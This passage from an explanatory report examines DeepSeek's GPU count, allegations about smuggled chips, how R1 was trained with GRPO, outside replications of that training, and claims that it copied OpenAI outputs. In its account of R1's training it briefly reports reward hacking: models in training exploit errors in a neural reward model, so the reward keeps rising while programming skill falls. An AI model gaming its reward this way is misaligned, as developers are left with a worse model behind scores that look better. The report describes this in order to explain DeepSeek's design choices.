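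Using a small part of the fleet for the main training run is also normal. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Patel gave the example of Meta, which trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s but had disclosed buying more than 400,000 GPUs. The training run used about 4% of that total, the same share as 2,048 out of 50,000. Meta uses most of its GPUs to run its products.

However, V3 doesn't require a large fleet either. If the experiments took two to four times the compute of the final run, as Lambert estimated, then V3 needed roughly 8 to 14 million GPU-hours in all. The 2,048-GPU cluster could have supplied that in about six to nine months, and on Patel's dating DeepSeek had it for about a year before V3 came out. (It was developing other models in that year too, so it probably did need more than this one cluster.)

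DeepSeek did not need many GPUs to serve users. In March 2025 it reported a GPU rental cost of $87,072 a day, which at $2 per GPU-hour covers about 1,800 GPUs running around the clock. Adding the V3 cluster brings the total to fewer than 4,000 GPUs, or 8% of the SemiAnalysis estimate. If that estimate is right, nearly all the other GPUs were used for research or High-Flyer's trading, or sat idle, and outsiders cannot observe any of this.

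In July 2025, SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) argued that DeepSeek deliberately used as little computing power as possible to serve customers. It processed very large groups of requests together, which made each user wait longer but kept most of its GPUs free for research. This explains how a company with tens of thousands of GPUs could run such a slow service, but a company short of GPUs would do the same. The free part of the article neither revises nor repeats SemiAnalysis's count of DeepSeek's GPUs.

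### Later claims about restricted chips

DeepSeek first admitted in September 2025 that it owned the A100s it used for its early R1 experiments, in material accompanying the revised R1 paper, according to a Reuters story in CTV News. This confirms the part of the SemiAnalysis estimate that was least controversial because High-Flyer had bought its A100s before the export controls. DeepSeek also says it trained R1 itself on H800s, which contradicts Chinese media reports, mentioned by CSIS, that it used H100s.

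The most direct official claim about H100s came in June 2025, when a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of them (Taipei Times, 2025). The official also said that DeepSeek had tried to get around the export controls through shell companies in Southeast Asia, but would not say whether it had succeeded. The official gave no count, so it is impossible to tell whether the claim supports SemiAnalysis's figure of 10,000 or draws on the same rumours. DeepSeek didn't answer questions about the claim. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek's Breakthrough Is "Fully" Compliant With US Export Restrictions* (Saleem) reports that Nvidia had taken the same position in January. Nvidia is better placed than most to know, but it has an obvious interest in giving that answer.

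Congress has added less evidence than its tone suggests. The House Select Committee on the CCP relied on SemiAnalysis for its chip count. It also cited a criminal case in Singapore, where authorities charged three people over exports of Nvidia chips that the committee said were going to DeepSeek. That case could eventually produce evidence, but the charges do not establish how many chips arrived or which kind.

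In January 2026, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, published a finding that points the other way. His letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) quotes internal Nvidia records, according to which V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek with its training efficiency, but they probably copied this wording from DeepSeek's own V3 paper, which it follows closely, including the phrase "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". The records show that Nvidia accepted DeepSeek's account internally, which is some evidence for it, but they are not an independent measurement.

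More recent allegations concern Blackwell chips and later models. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that smugglers had installed Blackwells in data centres abroad, waited for inspectors to approve them, then dismantled and shipped them to China for DeepSeek. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers", according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*.

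In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. Technical evidence may eventually matter more than such statements. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported in November that researchers had found "fingerprints" of the chips in Chinese models. If the claims about DeepSeek are true, they make it more plausible that the company also used smuggled H100s, but they don't help establish how many GPUs it had when it built V3 and R1.

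## Have others reproduced R1's reinforcement learning, and did R1 depend on OpenAI's outputs?

Outside teams have reproduced R1's reinforcement learning method on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and their best scores match DeepSeek's from the same starting model. Those models are far smaller than V3, so the results support DeepSeek's account of R1 but don't replicate the actual run. The results also make it plausible that R1 didn't need reasoning copied from OpenAI, but they can't establish what DeepSeek put into its training data.

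### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3's base model on questions whose answers a program can check. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* lists about 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded each answer for being correct and for keeping its reasoning inside a pair of tags. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score these answers, because a model in training tends to exploit such a network's mistakes.

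An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) turns these rewards into training signals. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 use the tags properly. The format reward is the same for every answer, so it cancels out, leaving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The software makes the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If only one answer had been correct, it would have got +3.87, so a correct answer is reinforced more strongly when correct answers are rarer. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every number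 is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Two restraints keep the training stable. A "clip" stops the software from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved a set amount, and a small penalty discourages drift from a recent copy of the model. The older standard algorithm, PPO, also trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

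DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the January 2025 preprint, or to 77.9% according to the revised paper. The difference may come from the last part of the run, since accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length at step 8,200.

### From R1-Zero to R1

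R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four further stages and published scores after each.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
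| Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The first examples were correct R1-Zero answers that human annotators and V3 had rewritten in a conversational style. After fine-tuning on them, V3's base model scored 19 points lower on AIME than R1-Zero, and the next stage made up most of the difference. The resulting model then generated about 600,000 correct reasoning answers. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, some of them from V3's training data, and fine-tuned the original base model on the combined set. The last stage used both checkable questions and rewards from neural networks that scored helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used those scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer use the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming.

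R1 gained little in mathematics over R1-Zero, and it scored lower on a Chinese olympiad test (78.8% against 88.1%). Most of the later work made the model more pleasant to use, so R1-Zero is the most important step to reproduce.

Lambert described the same four stages the day after R1 came out, in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025). He thought the first two were scaled-up versions of ideas already under discussion, and the last two were new applications of known techniques. He expected most researchers to skip R1-Zero, since anyone could now use R1's own outputs as the starting examples. He also noted omissions, above all the training questions and the exact rewards. DeepSeek described both in much more detail in September 2025 but still did not publish the questions with the paper. The revised text announces the questions' release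 but has the placeholder "xxx" instead of an address.

### Rerunning the tests and copying the outputs

People have used the word "reproduction" for three different things, and only one of them tests the reinforcement learning.

The easiest check is to rerun DeepSeek's tests on the models it released. The AI company Hugging Face did this in its *Open R1* project (2025) for six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Its scores on four benchmarks were within about one to three standard deviations of DeepSeek's. The largest gap was on AIME, where a 70-billion-parameter model scored 63.0 rather than the 70.0 DeepSeek reported. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, five of the six models scored higher than DeepSeek had reported. These models therefore perform about as well as DeepSeek claimed, but the results don't show how DeepSeek trained R1.

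Hugging Face instead repeated the distillation. It collected 350,000 checked answers from R1, fewer than half as many as DeepSeek had used, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them.

| Benchmark | Open R1's distilled model | DeepSeek's distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.4 | 37.4 |

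The lead on AIME means little, because DeepSeek's model has scored from 50.8 to 55.5 on that test in different runs. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so the deficit there is less likely to be due to chance. The experiment confirms that a small model can learn a great deal from R1's answers. But since those answers came from R1, the experiment can't show that reinforcement learning would produce them.

Open R1 also planned to replicate R1-Zero's training and then the full sequence from base model to finished model. Hugging Face announced in May 2025 that the distillation step was complete, but the project's page does not mark the other two steps as finished.

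### Reinforcement learning without R1's answers

The informative test is to start from a base model and let it learn from its own attempts. DeepSeek had provided a convenient target by running its method on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, where it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. Three teams trained the same base model:

- ByteDance and Tsinghua University researchers, in *DAPO* (2025), modified GRPO.
- Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, used PPO.
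- Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, applied a deliberately simple version of GRPO to ten base models, including this one.

| Training run on Qwen2.5-32B | Algorithm | Training questions | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | GRPO | not given | 47.0 |
| *DAPO* | Modified GRPO | 17,000 | 50 |
| Hu and colleagues | PPO | 129,000 | 48.1 |
| Zeng and colleagues | GRPO | 8,000 | 27.2 |

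The first two teams said they outperformed DeepSeek, but one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so it is safer to say they matched it. Zeng's team used far less data, all from two standard sets of school and competition problems, and cut answers off at 8,192 tokens.

Hu and colleagues also said they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps. This overstates their efficiency, because they generated 8,192 answers per step, compared with DeepSeek's 512. Their run of about 1,200 steps produced nearly 10 million answers, roughly twice the 5 million or so in DeepSeek's. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team's claim to have used half the steps is a fairer comparison, because its steps were the same size as DeepSeek's. That implies about 2.6 million answers, plus those it generated and discarded.

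DeepSeek's January description was not enough to get these results. When the ByteDance and Tsinghua team first ran standard GRPO, it reached only 30%, and *DAPO* suggested that DeepSeek might have left out critical details. The team then raised the score to 50% with five changes. It stopped penalising answers merely for hitting the length limit (36%), loosened the clip (38%), added a gradual penalty for excessive length (41%) and gave every token equal weight, whatever the length of its answer (42%). The last change brought the biggest gain (50%). The team discarded questions on which all 16 answers were right or all were wrong, because these provide no training signal, as the worked example showed.

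DeepSeek's September disclosures partly support the suspicion. With the usual clip of 0.2, a token with a 1% probability can rise to only 1.2% before training stops raising it. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team used 0.28, which allows 1.28%. For the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set the clip to 10, which allows 11%, and it calls this setting crucial in the revised paper. But the looser clip added only 2 points in the ByteDance and Tsinghua experiments, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

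Hu and colleagues used the usual clip range of 0.2. They updated the model only once per batch of answers, so it stayed the same as the version that generated them and the clip had little effect. DeepSeek made 16 updates per batch. PPO needed careful tuning of one parameter, which controls how it spreads credit over the tokens of an answer. Hu's team found that a value of 1.0 worked and that 0.95, a common default, made training unstable. DeepSeek later reported that 1.0 brought PPO close to GRPO and that 0.95 did considerably worse. Lambert had guessed in January that many of the algorithm's small details would prove interchangeable, and these results support his guess.

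Still, these teams reproduced DeepSeek's side experiment, not R1-Zero. V3 has about 20 times as many parameters as the Qwen model, although it uses only a small share of them for each token. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME, while the best of the 32-billion-parameter runs reached 50%. DeepSeek also reported that reinforcement learning gave no meaningful gains on AIME in early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues raised the average score of each of their ten models, but the smaller ones gained mostly on easier tests. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rose from 39.7% to 79.2% on grade-school problems but stayed at 0.2% on AIME. The strength of the base model clearly matters a great deal, and a run on a 32-billion-parameter model can't show how much of R1-Zero's score came from V3.

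### Does the training teach reasoning or select it?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the R1 paper for *Nature*, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the method needs a model that already guesses well. Training can move the right answer to the top if it is among the model's first 15 or so guesses, but there is nothing to reward if every guess is wrong. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of producing a correct answer in 16 attempts, so most sets of 16 attempts would give training nothing to reward. This fits DeepSeek's failures with small models.

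Another question is whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If reinforcement learning only makes the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, the original model should solve as many problems when given enough attempts. In an earlier mathematics project, DeepSeek's researchers found that reinforcement learning did not increase the number of problems solved this way.

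Zeng and colleagues found the opposite for Mistral-Small-24B. Its trained version stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of the base model, even with up to 128 attempts per problem. They took this as strong evidence that the training improves reasoning itself. The gap is hard to explain by reordering alone, but the comparison covers only one model and two small competitions. Base models also often ramble without finishing an answer, so part of the gain may come from learning to stop.

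DeepSeek also made the stronger claim that R1-Zero had developed habits such as checking its own work without being taught them. The paper shows an "aha moment" in which the model interrupts its algebra and starts again, and reports that words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common during training. This is weak evidence, partly because longer answers contain more of every word and R1-Zero's answers grew much longer. The sharpest rise in "wait" came after step 8,000, around when DeepSeek doubled the length limit. Zeng and colleagues also found that keywords are a poor guide to these habits. In one of their models, such words stayed rare while GPT-4o, which they used to label the answers, found increasing amounts of checking and backtracking.

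By their better measure, reflective behaviour in Mistral-Small-24B rose from almost none to about half of all answers during reinforcement learning. But Qwen2.5-7B and 32B often showed it beforehand and changed little afterwards, which the researchers attribute to synthetic text in Qwen's original training data. Reinforcement learning can therefore bring out reflection in a model that rarely shows it, but the Qwen2.5-32B runs in the table above are not evidence of this, because that model already reflected often. V3 may also have shown some reflection before reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek writes that its base model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data".

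Kambhampati doubts that the written reasoning reveals much about how the model gets its answers. The training rewards every token of a response that reaches a correct answer, including the dead ends, so the text doesn't have to describe a sound process. DeepSeek concedes part of this in *DeepSeek-R1*, saying that R1's vivid first-person style mainly reflects its engineers' choices and should not be taken for human-like intelligence.

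### Did DeepSeek copy from OpenAI?

In January 2025, media reported that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Thompson and SemiAnalysis voiced similar suspicions. Whether R1 learned to reason by imitating OpenAI's models is a separate question from whether any text from those models got into its training.

According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told referees during peer review that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. However, the revised paper states that some web pages in V3's training data contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly. DeepSeek says that it collected these pages through ordinary web crawling and did not deliberately add synthetic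 data in the final phase of pretraining.

The denial covers only reasoning examples. DeepSeek also trained R1 on 200,000 other examples, some of them taken from the data it had used to turn V3 into a chat model.

In its defence, DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024. OpenAI launched o1 a month later, so the model could not have picked up o1's style of reasoning from the web. After this training, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's conventionally tuned version. This is good evidence that the method works without examples from o1, though Qwen's data may have included text from older OpenAI models.

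Outside experts mostly found the denial credible. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be 100% sure R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought other labs' replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them.

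The 32-billion-parameter runs support Tunstall's judgement, at least at that scale. They remove the reason the charge had seemed persuasive, that DeepSeek could hardly have got such results any other way. But a lab without a strong reasoning model of its own might still imitate someone else's, because doing so could save a lot of work. DeepSeek reported that Qwen2.5-32B reached 72.6% on AIME after learning from R1's answers, compared with 47.0% through reinforcement learning alone. Investigators would need DeepSeek's unpublished training data, or OpenAI's records of who requested which outputs, to settle what DeepSeek did.

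The accusation resurfaced in September 2026, when three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. This would be relevant to R1 only if there were evidence that DeepSeek collected the outputs before January 2025 and used them to train R1 or V3. Evidence about later models would make the suspicion more plausible but would not show how DeepSeek trained R1.
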